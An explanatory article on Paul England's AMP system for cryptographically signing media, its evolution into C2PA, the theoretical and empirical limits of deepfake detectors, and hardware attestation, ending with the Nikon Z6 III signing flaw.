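# Paul England's case for cryptographic media provenance over deepfake detection

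## Paul England and the system for signing media

Media provenance is a record of where a photograph, video or sound recording came from and what anyone has done to it since. Publishers can protect this record with cryptography, so a viewer's browser can check who released a file and whether it has changed since. Interest in the technique grew in the late 2010s with the spread of deepfakes, realistic fake video and audio that machine-learning software generates or alters. The main alternative is detection, which means examining the content itself, usually with a trained classifier, to judge whether it is synthetic or manipulated.

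Paul England is a security engineer at Microsoft and the first author of the design Authentication of Media via Provenance, or AMP. In *AMP*, England, Malvar and colleagues (2020) expect better fakes to eventually defeat detectors, so they propose that publishers sign their genuine work and that browsers and video players check the signatures.

### England's career and public record

England came to news media from computer hardware. He has a doctorate in condensed matter physics, according to a biography from ERVA, a US engineering research alliance, and Microsoft's *Cloud and Infrastructure Security* page lists him as a Distinguished Engineer in the company's research division. His best-known work is on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that stores keys and records which software a computer has started. The Trusted Computing Group (2022), the industry body that publishes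 the TPM specification, gave him its highest award. It credited him with introducing attestation, sealing and platform configuration registers to the original specification, leading the Microsoft team that delivered TPM 2.0, and developing the DICE concept.

England's work became connected to journalism through Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who described how it happened in a Microsoft blog post in February 2021. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, Horvitz went through several deepfake videos of political leaders with the director of a major news organisation, who asked him what could be done. Horvitz sketched an answer that combined watermarks, strong security and a way of tracking permitted changes to a file. He then recruited England, the signal-processing researcher Henrique Malvar, and Cédric Fournet and Manuel Costa, who had led Microsoft's work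 on a secure shared ledger.

He asked them whether they could build a "glass-to-glass" system, in which the pixels on a viewer's screen would properly represent the light that reached the camera's sensor. The system should pass or fail each file according to whether anyone had changed it beyond normal editing and transmission. The group spent hours at a whiteboard proposing designs and attacking them. Jay Stokes and Andrew Jenks, among others, joined later, and the work resulted in AMP. By this account, Horvitz had the original idea and the group designed the system. AMP is narrower than the system he described. Recording devices may create AMP records, but most of the design covers the path from publisher to screen.

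England has published very little on his own. The 2020 preprint of the AMP paper has nineteen authors, and the version that England, Malvar and colleagues presented at a multimedia conference in 2021 has twenty. He also co-wrote a paper with staff of the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The New York Times. Patent Leaderboard's *Paul England* page lists two relevant patents: one on fragile watermarking, issued in September 2024 and shared with Malvar and Horvitz, and one on live streaming, issued in March 2025 and shared with Jenks and others. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, from January 2026, has twelve authors, including England. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* presents the study's findings to a general audience.

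The only item England presents alone is a short "Tech Minutes" video about AMP. Microsoft's *Project Origin* page gives it a one-line description and no transcript. England does not appear to have written an essay or blog post on his own arguing for provenance over detection, so the claims that follow are the group's unless credited to him.

### One news video through AMP

A hash is a short value that software computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. AMP uses a standard method, SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a viewer also needs a certificate, a signed statement by a trusted authority that the key belongs to a named party. AMP's central object is the manifest,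 a signed data structure that ties a media file's hashes to its publisher, its description and any source files that went into it.

For a photograph, the publisher hashes the file, puts the hash in a manifest and signs the manifest. Video is harder because viewers don't want to download a whole programme before the player can check it. They also jump back and forth, and the player switches between quality levels to suit the connection. AMP therefore hashes a video in chunks.

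England and colleagues use an invented broadcaster, the Western Broadcasting Company, as an example. Suppose its northern bureau publishes a news clip that divides into seven chunks of a few seconds each. The bureau's software first makes copies of the clip at several quality levels and hides a watermark in them. It then hashes each chunk, which has to come after the watermarking because a watermark changes the file.

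The simplest manifest lists the chunk hashes in order. A long video produces a long list, though, and the player would need all of it before it could begin. For the common MP4 format AMP can instead arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash covers the two below it. Writing H for the hash function and | for joining two values end to end, the tree for seven chunks is:

- Bottom row: D0,0 to D0,6 are the hashes of the seven chunks, and the eighth place is empty.
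- Next row: D1,0 = H(D0,0 | D0,1), D1,1 = H(D0,2 | D0,3), D1,2 = H(D0,4 | D0,5), and D1,3 = D0,6, which moves up unchanged because it has no partner.
- Next row: D2,0 = H(D1,0 | D1,1) and D2,1 = H(D1,2 | D1,3).
- Top: D3,0 = H(D2,0 | D2,1).

The manifest needs only one row of the hash tree, for instance D2,0 and D2,1. With only that row, a player would have to read the first four chunks, about half the clip, before it could compute D2,0 and compare it with the manifest. So the publisher includes a few extra hashes in the video alongside each chunk. The first chunk comes with D0,1 and D1,1. The player hashes the chunk to get D0,0, combines that with D0,1 to get D1,0, combines that with D1,1, and checks that the result matches D2,0 in the signed manifest.

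Both versions of the AMP paper print D1,2 instead of D1,1. This must be a mistake, since D1,2 is under D2,1 and isn't used to compute D2,0. In an appendix to the preprint, England and colleagues correctly state that a chunk carries every non-empty hash the player needs to get from that chunk to a value in the manifest. By this rule, the seventh chunk carries only D1,2.

The bureau now signs the manifest with its private key. Its certificate comes from the broadcaster, whose own certificate comes from a coalition of publishers and technology companies that vouches for its members' identities. A player that trusts the coalition can follow this chain down to the bureau. England and colleagues stress this step because matching hashes show only that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, while the certificate identifies the signer. A viewer who knows the publisher still has to decide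 whether to believe the story.

Next the bureau registers the manifest on a ledger, a shared log that members can add to but not rewrite. The entry consists of the manifest's hash, which serves as its identifier, and a copyright notice, with the publisher's signature over both. The notice gives publishers a legally enforceable way to act against fake or misleading manifests. In return the bureau gets a signed receipt, which anyone can check with the ledger's public key without contacting the ledger. The ledger runs on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which relies partly on secure hardware. A publisher that wants to withdraw a manifest cannot delete the entry and has to add a revocation to the log.

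Finally, the bureau uploads the manifest to a searchable database and releases the clip. England and colleagues built the database because most websites would discard the manifest. They meant it as a stopgap and hoped that manifests would eventually be embedded in media files, which required changes to browser standards.

When someone plays the clip, the player hashes the chunks as they arrive and looks up the hashes in the database, which returns the manifest and the receipt. The player then checks the bureau's signature and certificate. It also hashes the manifest, confirms that the receipt contains this hash, and verifies the ledger's signature on the receipt. The group built a browser extension that did this for YouTube videos and displayed a green check mark when a clip passed. The extension was clumsy because it had to download a second copy of the video to get chunks of the right size.

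Suppose someone replaces the third chunk with a doctored one. The player hashes it and gets a value different from D0,2. It combines that value with the third chunk's accompanying hashes, D0,3 and D1,0, and the result does not match D2,0. The other six chunks still pass because each comes with the original hashes it needs, so the player can tell which few seconds changed. Rewriting the accompanying hashes would not help the forger, who would need the bureau's private key or a way to break SHA-256.

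A player that has the manifest and finds a mismatch may warn the viewer, according to the technical page of Microsoft's *Project Origin*. But a forger can discard the manifest, and the extension that England and colleagues describe left its icon blank when it could not authenticate a video. Viewers would see the same blank icon for any video that nobody had registered, which in 2020 meant practically all of them. The group expected this gap in coverage to be the biggest obstacle to adoption. They advised showing viewers a signal only when there was something useful to report, and starting to flag missing authentication once most media had it.

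### When the file changes on the way

Doctored files are rare compared with files that a platform has only compressed. Social networks and content delivery networks (CDNs, which store copies of files close to viewers) routinely re-encode video for smaller screens and slower connections. The re-encoded video looks the same to a person, but its bits are entirely different, so its hashes no longer match the originals. Microsoft describes one alternative, "soft hashing", which produces a fingerprint that survives modest changes such as recompression. The AMP papers keep strict hashes and handle re-encoding in other ways.

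If the publisher makes the copies, it can list them all in one manifest. The AMP term for these versions is "facsimiles". A clip in two formats at five quality levels has ten facsimiles, and a player needs the hashes for only the one it is showing. AMP has no technical test for what counts as a facsimile, so the viewer must trust the publisher that the versions match.

Another company often makes the copy, and it can sign a transformation manifest that points to the original's manifest and records what was done. The preprint provides for four kinds of derived work: a plain re-encoding, a complete copy inside a larger work, a partial copy and an edited copy. A news programme's producers can use the same mechanism to show which clips they used.

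England and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents a dishonest company from signing an unrelated video and naming a genuine broadcast as its source. The manifest leaves an auditable trail to whoever signed the claim, and the viewer's software has to decide whether to trust that signer. The group suggests remedies such as terms of service and a rule that players consider only the oldest manifest for a file. They leave the handling of disputes outside the design, which is a large omission in a system with thousands of signers.

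If a platform re-encodes a clip without registering the new version, AMP relies on a watermark, a faint noise-like pattern in the media itself. The watermark carries an identifier for the clip, a web address for the publisher and a signature over both. The player extracts them, checks the signature and contacts the publisher to find the original. England and colleagues call the watermark fragile because they tune it to survive light editing and to disappear under heavier changes, such as a replaced face or passage. Reading it requires no secret key, so any company along the distribution path can do it. Because the signature does not cover the surrounding sound, a valid watermark leads the player to something it can compare the copy with but does not prove that the copy is authentic.

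Only the audio watermark existed by 2021. It worked on sound recordings and on videos with a soundtrack, and the group left watermarks for images and silent video to future research. They tested it on four YouTube videos, using a standard score for audible distortion that runs from 0 (none) to −4 (severe). The average scores were between −0.74 and −1.51. These seem slightly at odds with their statement that preliminary experiments found no audible distortion, though four videos are too few to draw firm conclusions.

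### Could the ledger keep up?

A ledger for the world's media would have to be fast, but many blockchains are slow. England and colleagues assumed that publishers would add as many as one billion entries a day, or about 11,575 a second. They tested their ledger with short strings, each made up of a manifest's hash and a copyright notice, and measured the highest rate it could sustain.

| Where the ledger ran | Entries per second, one machine | Entries per second, seven machines | Average delay, seven machines |
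|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud region | 34,316 | 30,013 | 164 milliseconds |
| Two regions, US and Europe | 34,316 | 30,500 | 248 milliseconds |
| Microsoft's own data centre | 57,433 | 49,237 | 140 milliseconds |

Even the slowest arrangement ran at more than two and a half times the required rate. The billion-a-day figure is a guess about future demand, and averaging it over 24 hours hides the busy periods, but the result leaves a fair amount of room for error. For comparison, the group built an equivalent application on Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used business blockchain. On three machines in the same data centre, it reached 1,726 entries a second, compared with 52,798 for CCF on three machines.

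The group underestimated the size of the manifest database by a factor of about 100. They assumed 10,000 publishers, each posting 100 ten-minute clips a day, with every clip cut into ten-second chunks and re-encoded in 99 further versions. That comes to 2.2 trillion chunks a year. At 64 bytes per chunk, they put the index at 1.4 terabytes, small enough for a single cloud machine. The index would actually take up about 140 terabytes; the smaller figure covers only the 22 billion chunks of the original clips. The mistake does not rule out the design, since an operator can split the index across many machines, as the group points out, but the database would be a bigger undertaking than they estimated.

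### From AMP to C2PA

AMP needed adoption as well as speed, because signatures are of little use unless publishers create them and browsers check them. In 2020 Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times set up Project Origin to work on provenance for news, with AMP as its technology. Adobe was meanwhile leading the Content Authenticity Initiative, which focused on tools for creating media, while AMP had focused on distribution. The two efforts merged in February 2021, when Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and the image-verification company Truepic to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes an open standard for signed manifests.

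Several of AMP's authors joined this work, and by 2024 Andrew Jenks chaired the coalition, according to a Microsoft feature on deepfakes. In February of that year, Horvitz (2024) reported in *Together* that OpenAI, Meta and Google had announced they would join the companies using the standard, whose manifests are publicly called Content Credentials.

C2PA drew on both AMP and Adobe's initiative, so not all of its similarities to AMP came from AMP. Still, the standard shares AMP's core design. A C2PA manifest uses hashes to bind a publisher's signed statements to a file, relies on certificates to identify the signer, and refers to the source works, which C2PA calls ingredients. The standard also supports hash trees for MP4 video, and watermarks that help software find a manifest after a platform has stripped it out. The manifest usually travels inside the file, as England and colleagues had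 hoped manifests eventually would. C2PA does not require a receipt from a shared ledger for a manifest to be valid.

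## Why England expects detection to fail and signatures to last

England and colleagues grant that detectors may help for a while but call detection "destined to fail" as fakes improve. In an earlier abstract, they expected that "within a short period of time" neither people nor algorithms would reliably tell fake from real. They changed that phrase to "soon" in the 2021 version.

The AMP paper spends only a few sentences on the forecast, so a reader has to fill in some of the reasoning. It comes to four premises:

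1. Generators of fake media keep improving. England and colleagues state this outright.
2. Detectors depend on differences between real and fake media, and improvement removes those differences. They only hint at this. They mention subtle artifacts that experts and classifiers can still find in some fakes, and they expect progress to put an end to that.
3. Forging a signature gets no easier as fakes become more realistic. They never make this comparison, but the argument needs it.
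4. Viewers can judge media by its source. They state this as an aim: people should be able to rely on a producer's reputation when deciding what to trust.

The premise about forgery is the safest. A signature check does not depend on how the picture looks, so a flawless imitation of a BBC bulletin fails it just as a crude one does. England and colleagues assume that the hash and signature algorithms are sound and that publishers' and viewers' computers are secure. Those assumptions can fail, for instance when someone steals a key, but a better image generator does not break them.

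However, a signature shows who vouches for a file, not whether the file is fake. Even if detection fails completely, signatures can replace it only if knowing a file's source lets people decide what to believe.

### A limit on every detector

The premise about vanishing differences has a mathematical version from other researchers. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform. The paper is about text, but the theorem holds for any two kinds of data.

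The argument uses a measure called total variation distance (TV). For any set of possible files, a real file and a fake each have some probability of belonging to it. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 when real and fake files follow the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap.

A detector gives each file a score and flags those above a threshold as fake. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate (TPR), the share of fakes flagged, but also the false positive rate (FPR), the share of real files flagged. The curve of TPR against FPR is called the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, is a common measure of a detector's quality. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

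The files that a detector flags are themselves a set, so the gap between TPR and FPR can never exceed TV. The best possible curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 where FPR equals 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV²)/2 and the area under the flat part is TV, which gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, no detector can score above 0.595, and a detector that wrongly flags at most 1% of real files can catch at most 11% of the fakes. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

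The theorem doesn't show that TV shrinks as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume this and offer some evidence from small networks trained on artificial data and four sizes of the language model GPT-2, where their estimates of TV fell as the models grew. This is thin support for a claim about images and video in 2026. Greater realism also doesn't guarantee a smaller TV, because an image can fool every viewer while its pixels keep a statistical trace that software can find.

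*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) gives a related proof that applies directly to deepfake images. A useful detector should give the same answer after small changes to an image, but the proof shows a trade-off between this tolerance and accuracy.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but note that it applies to a single sample. Someone checking whether a Twitter account is a bot can collect many posts. If the posts are independent and come from one source, the TV between a batch of human posts and a batch of machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. Reaching an AUROC of ε requires a number of posts at least proportional to (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε)), where TV is measured on single posts, so halving it roughly quadruples the posts needed. Detection therefore stays possible unless human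 and machine text have identical distributions.

That would help a platform investigate an account that posts all day, but it would help much less with a single leaked recording or an account that mixes real and fake material.

### Has the forecast come true?

The prediction gave no date beyond "soon," but more than five years have passed since. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), the newest Microsoft assessment, which England co-wrote, estimates that detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. The paper presents this figure as speculation based on Microsoft's own detectors.

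They cite research that found off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70% on hard benchmarks, meaning that less than 70% of the files flagged as fake really were. Deliberate attacks do more damage. In other work they cite, attacks often pushed the share of deepfakes caught below 70%, and sometimes below 30%. Training can help detectors resist attacks. In Microsoft's own experiments, attackers who could see only a detector's answers succeeded 41% of the time, but only 2% of the time after the team trained the detector on images made to fool it. That result covers attacks the team had prepared for, and a new attack might do better.

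Independent tests show how quickly detectors age. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 real images and as many generated ones, using 2025 or 2026 versions of 26 generators. They first ran 15 published detectors as released. Most scored near 50%, no better than guessing, and three caught at most 0.2% of the fakes because they labelled almost everything real. The team then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images and tested them on the rest and on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three of these detectors and of MAFDNet, the team's own detector.

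| Detector | As released, AIGI-26 | Retrained, AIGI-26 | Retrained, DailyBench | Retrained, Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 52.8 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 66.3 |
| MAFDNet (2026) | – | 88.5 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

The jump after retraining means that new generators still leave traces. MAFDNet caught 87.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the real images. The gap between those rates cannot exceed TV, so the TV between the real and fake images in this benchmark must be at least 0.77, far above the 0.1 at which detection becomes hopeless. Some of that TV may reflect how the team chose the images, although they matched the topics and re-encoded every file in the same format. The fall to about 70% elsewhere suggests that part of what MAFDNet learned applies only to this benchmark.

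Other detectors generalise better. FOX, the detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), averaged an AUROC of 0.934 on 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Veo 3. This is strong evidence against the forecast as England and colleagues worded it.

Detectors do worse on distorted images. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing them, distorting the images lowered the average AUROC of off-the-shelf detectors from 0.72 to 0.54. Even detectors trained on the dataset fell from 0.87 to 0.65.

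Results from a real platform are also discouraging. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six systems, without retraining them, on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. Half were labelled AI-generated, based mainly on Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checks. The detector RINE caught 75% of the fakes from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, fell from 82% to 62%. False alarms stayed roughly level. The sample contains only fakes that somebody had already noticed, and the systems might have done worse on the rest.

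As of late 2026, England's forecast is wrong about what algorithms can do, but fairly accurate about what happens to a detector that nobody updates. This still favours signatures, because publishers don't have to change how they sign whenever a new generator comes out. But lower upkeep is a weaker argument for signatures than the claim that detection must fail.

England and colleagues made the same forecast about people, and the X study provides some indirect evidence on it. Raters reached agreement on at least one note for 36% of the AI-generated videos, compared with about 30% of other misleading videos. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws and outside verification tools may have made the AI-generated videos easier to settle. The raters were volunteers who chose to investigate, so someone scrolling through a feed would probably do worse.

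### What 95% accuracy means for a million images

Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 1% are fake. Its detector correctly labels 95% of the fakes and 95% of the real images, in line with Microsoft's estimate for favourable conditions. The detector catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 real images, so only about 16% of its 59,000 flags are correct.

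This problem tends not to show up in benchmarks because they often contain as many fakes as real images. On such a test, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. On the platform, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of real images for even half of its flags to be right.

The detector is far more reliable when it passes an image. Of the 941,000 images it doesn't flag, only 500 are fake, or about one in 1,900, so viewers would have good reason to trust them. Young and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the better a detector performs, the more people trust it and the more harm its remaining errors can do. They worry most about missed fakes, which would circulate with a trusted detector's apparent approval.

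They don't measure this effect, and it is unclear how often it would outweigh the benefit of fewer errors. If a detector improved from 95% to 99%, it would miss 100 out of 10,000 fakes instead of 500. The missed fakes would do more total harm only if each did, on average, more than five times as much damage as before. This could happen with one convincing video just before an election, but for most fakes the better detector still looks like an improvement. Signatures have the same weakness, since a forger with a stolen key benefits from the trust people place in them.

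Young and colleagues also describe an attack that works even when the detector is right. The attacker feeds a genuine photograph into an image generator to get a near copy. The detector correctly labels the copy synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as proof that the original is fake. A more accurate detector would not help. They conclude that only a digital signature on the original offers trustworthy protection against such claims, which makes the attack one of the better arguments for signing.

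Attackers can also learn a detector's weaknesses by submitting images and studying the results. Young and colleagues therefore recommend limiting access to trusted partners, capping the number of queries and hiding the detector's confidence scores. The public could make little direct use of such a detector, whereas anyone with the public key can check a signature.

### Do viewers judge media by its source?

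England and colleagues wanted a sign, inspired by the padlock that browsers show for secure websites, to show viewers that software had traced a video to its publisher. As evidence that this would help, they cite a 2020 study by Imani Sherman, Elissa Redmiles and Jack Stokes, *Designing Indicators to Combat Fake Media*. Redmiles and Stokes also co-wrote the AMP paper, so the study is not independent support. The AMP paper describes it in two sentences, without figures, as a mixed-method study with evidence that provenance would be very helpful to viewers. It leaves for future work the question of how best to present provenance.

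As of 2026, Young and colleagues still left detailed studies of viewers to later work. They report general confusion about what provenance and watermarks are for, and note that platforms display provenance in very different ways. Of the four premises, this one has the least support in the papers England has co-written. A good test would show people true and false posts, with and without a verified-source label, and measure whether the label improves their judgement. It would also need to check for side effects, such as viewers doubting genuine footage that has no label or believing a false story because the signature is valid.

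A signature does not show that content is true, even to viewers who pay attention to sources. Young and colleagues agree, and say that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. This matters in practice because much visual misinformation contains nothing fake. Chrysidis and colleagues examined about 66,000 notes on misleading image posts and classified 60% of the cases as authentic pictures in a false context. The figure for videos was 76%.

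A perfect detector would classify all of those pictures as real. Provenance could do better, since a record of who published a photograph and when might show that a picture of "today's flood" is three years old. But this works only if someone signed the original and the viewer looks at the record. Judging by reputation also works better for known publishers than for strangers, because most people learn very little from the verified name of a bystander who filmed something on a phone.

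### Media that nobody signs

Most authentic media has no signature. The AMP plan was to flag missing authentication once most media had it, but "most" may not be enough. Take the same million images and suppose that no fake carries a valid signature. If people sign half of the genuine images, only 2% of the unsigned ones are fake. If they sign 90%, the figure rises to 9%, so most warnings would still be on genuine images. People would have to sign about 95% of genuine images before a missing signature was as informative as a flag from the 95% detector.

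Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more suspicious of unsigned media as signatures spread. They worry about people who record human rights abuses without access to provenance tools, and say that judging such footage may require other contextual or forensic evidence. This only partly answers the objection, because investigators can gather that evidence but most viewers won't.

Another objection is that people who make harmful fakes will not label them. Young and colleagues acknowledge that malicious content from open-source models, which anyone can download and run, will carry no provenance or watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues similarly note that an attacker can avoid watermarks in generated text by using a model that doesn't add them. This problem is serious for any scheme that relies on AI companies to mark synthetic media. It is less serious for AMP, which relies on genuine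 publishers to sign their media and needs no cooperation from forgers.

Detectors are still useful because AMP cannot judge unsigned clips. In the AMP paper, England and colleagues call detection research "orthogonal" to provenance and say that the AMP service could include detectors. Young and colleagues give detection a larger role, as a last resort for media that has escaped the other methods and as the main defence against hostile use of open-source or custom-built models. The 2021 paper predicted that detection would fail, while the 2026 study says only that it can never be completely reliable, because generators and detectors will keep improving in response to each other. England co-wrote both, and the later, more modest claim fits the evidence better.

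## What secure hardware adds to a signature

Signatures may age better than detectors, but a valid signature shows only that someone used a particular key, not that an honest camera or program did. A thief with a newspaper's key or malware on the newspaper's computer can sign a fake that passes every check. England and colleagues set this problem aside in AMP by assuming that publishers' and viewers' computers, the AMP web service, and the ledger's trusted hardware are secure.

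The problem matters more for C2PA, whose manifests can include a statement that a camera captured the picture. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who removes the manifest and watermark from an AI-generated image, for instance by taking a screenshot. The attacker then signs the copy with a certificate stolen from someone's device and adds a statement that it came from a camera. A viewer's software would find an intact file and a valid signature, and would catch the fraud only if someone had noticed and reported the theft.

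England worked on hardware security long before AMP, and several of the tools that the Trusted Computing Group credits to him address this gap. They let a device prove which software it is running, and they can keep a key away from any other software.

### Recording and proving what a device runs

A TPM contains platform configuration registers (PCRs), each of which holds a single hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain in an introduction to the chip. It can only send the TPM a new hash, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

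new value = H(old value | new measurement)

The notation is the same as in AMP's hash tree, and a "measurement" is the hash of a piece of software. In measured boot, each program measures the next one before running it. Suppose a computer starts a boot loader, then an operating system, then a signing program, with measurements m1, m2 and m3. The register starts at P0, a string of zeros, and changes three times:

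- P1 = H(P0 | m1)
- P2 = H(P1 | m2)
- P3 = H(P2 | m3)

If an attacker replaces the operating system, the boot loader measures the replacement before it runs, so the register already holds the wrong value. The malicious system can send the TPM more hashes, but finding one that turns the wrong value into P3 would mean breaking the hash function. Restarting the computer clears the register, but then the boot loader measures the malicious system again.

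Measured boot records a malicious system but doesn't stop it from running. The record also depends on the first program in the chain, which nothing measures. Manufacturers therefore store that program where the owner can't change it, as part of the hardware root of trust, which must behave correctly for everything above it to be secure. Software is measured only when it loads, so the register doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the approved operating system.

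Attestation lets a remote service check the record. The service sends the device a fresh random number, and the TPM returns a quote, which is a signed report containing that number and the TPM's register values. The service compares the values with those of approved software, and the random number stops the device from reusing an old quote. According to C2PA's specification for attestation, the key that signs quotes cannot make ordinary signatures. Otherwise, malware could write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

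Sealing uses the same record to control access to data. The owner's software gives the TPM a secret, such as a signing key, along with the register values that must be present before the TPM will release it. If the device starts with different software, the values don't match and the TPM doesn't release the key. A stricter arrangement keeps the key inside the TPM, which signs on the software's behalf only while the registers match.

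Many small devices have no TPM because of its cost and size. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a concept England developed, needs much less hardware. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret, U. When the device starts, the hardware takes a measurement, m1, of the first layer of software and computes C1 = F(U, m1), where F is a function nobody can practically reverse. The hardware passes C1 to that layer and blocks all access to U until the next restart. The first layer then measures the second and computes C2 = F(C1, m2), and so on. Each layer derives its keys from the value it receives, so altered firmware gets different keys and cannot recover the old ones. This gives DICE an effect similar to sealing without a separate chip to store registers.

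### A camera that signs only with approved firmware

Suppose a manufacturer used these tools in a news camera. The camera is hypothetical, not a design that England has published, but C2PA's attestation specification describes the main steps for devices in general:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts an attestation key and its certificate in the camera's security chip.
2. When the photographer turns the camera on, measured boot records the firmware in the chip's registers.
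3. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and asks the chip for a quote that covers the public key.
4. An online service checks that the camera is genuine and the firmware is on its approved list. It then issues a certificate for the new key.
5. The camera seals the private key to the approved firmware and uses it to sign a manifest for each photograph.

C2PA calls this implicit attestation. The viewer's software checks an ordinary signature and needs no information about the camera's chip, because the service examined the quote before issuing the certificate. C2PA also allows explicit attestation, which puts the quote in the manifest. That gives the viewer's software more evidence but requires it to interpret quotes from many kinds of hardware, and according to the specification, the main technologies are not compatible with one another.

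The design would stop a photographer from using modified firmware to sign any file placed on the memory card, because the key would not unseal. Copying the camera's storage to another device would not help, because only the original chip can unseal the key. A firmware update would also stop the key from unsealing, so the camera would have to enrol again or the manufacturer would have to approve the new version in advance.

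Someone could still photograph a high-quality screen showing a fake. The approved firmware would sign a real photograph of the screen, so the manifest would be accurate, but the picture would still deceive people. A signed time would make it hard to pass off the picture as an old one, but would not help against a fake of an event said to have happened the same day. Distance readings from a second sensor might reveal the flat screen, though this goes beyond what attestation provides.

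The design also wouldn't protect against a flaw in the approved firmware. The chip would correctly report that the camera was running the manufacturer's software, but that software would sign something it should have rejected.

### Cloud services, phones, PCs and cameras

How much a signature proves therefore depends on who controls the device that makes it. Young and colleagues rate cloud services highest. Data centres have many layers of protection, but the researchers attach most importance to the administrators, who have good reason to run the service properly and can be trusted to do so. Cloud signing works well for an AI company labelling its own images because the company generates and signs them in the same place. A cloud service that signs a photograph from someone's phone has less evidence of where the photograph came from, because it was taken outside the service.

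AMP's ledger relies on secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. England and colleagues name Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) as an example. With an enclave, users rely less on administrators and more on the chip. Trusting the chip is a substantial assumption, because researchers have published attacks that extract secrets from SGX enclaves. If the enclave's protection failed, an attacker who controlled the ledger's machines might be able to issue false receipts, but would still need a publisher's private key to sign a manifest in that publisher's name.

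Young and colleagues consider the problem "relatively tractable" on phones. Android and iOS keep each app's code and data away from other apps and from the phone's owner. They can also detect whether someone has rooted the phone (removed the restrictions on what its owner can do) and report whether the signing program is running unmodified.

PCs are much harder to secure because their owners usually have administrator access, which on most operating systems lets them replace, modify or debug any program. A TPM can stop the owner from copying a signing key but does much less to control which program uses it. An administrator could alter a photo editor so that it records an AI-generated picture as a camera image. The editor could then get a valid signature on that false record without the key ever leaving the chip.

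Measured boot alone doesn't solve this. A PC runs thousands of programs in no fixed order, and a record that covers only startup would not include later changes to the photo editor. Young and colleagues say that PC software would need significant redesign, with parts of each application running inside enclaves. The system might also need secure connections to cameras and microphones, a fixed list of programs allowed to request signatures, and a ban on statements typed by the user. Such a PC would be less useful for ordinary editing, which often combines files from many sources.

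The study distinguishes basic point-and-shoot cameras from professional ones, which may have secure chips or protected zones. It concludes that a conventional offline recording device cannot support high-confidence results, and that trustworthy records from cameras require enclaves, because the person holding the camera may want to deceive. If that person can change the program that writes the manifest, the manifest may contain false statements before anyone signs it.

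An enclave puts that program and its key out of the owner's reach. But it adds little if it signs any image the main processor sends it, so the path from the sensor needs protection as well. Young and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss inputs to enclaves.

Checking signatures on a personal device is less risky than making them because, as Young and colleagues point out, an owner who tampers with the checking software mostly deceives himself. Malware, however, could replace a correct result with a false one before the viewer sees it.

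### Nikon's camera and Google's phone

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera with firmware version 2.00. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Eight days after the release, the company confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots, could include an image from a camera without the signing feature and sign the result. The feature was officially in beta at the time, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

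Horshack later got his camera to sign a digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, rather than a photograph of a screen showing it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the attack as a way to bypass the authenticity check. Nikon's firmware signed the picture, so Horshack didn't need to break the signature algorithm or steal the key. Attestation would not have caught this, since the camera was running the software that Nikon had approved.

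Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that neither step was fully effective at first. The suspension stopped cameras from getting new certificates, but a camera that had not connected to Nikon's cloud service since then could keep signing with its old one. The available checking tools could look up whether a certificate was still valid but did not do so by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his fake images failed it. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic.

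It is unclear whether Nikon has resumed the service. Firmware 2.01, released in October 2026, fixed faults in exposure and autofocus, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) includes nothing about signing.

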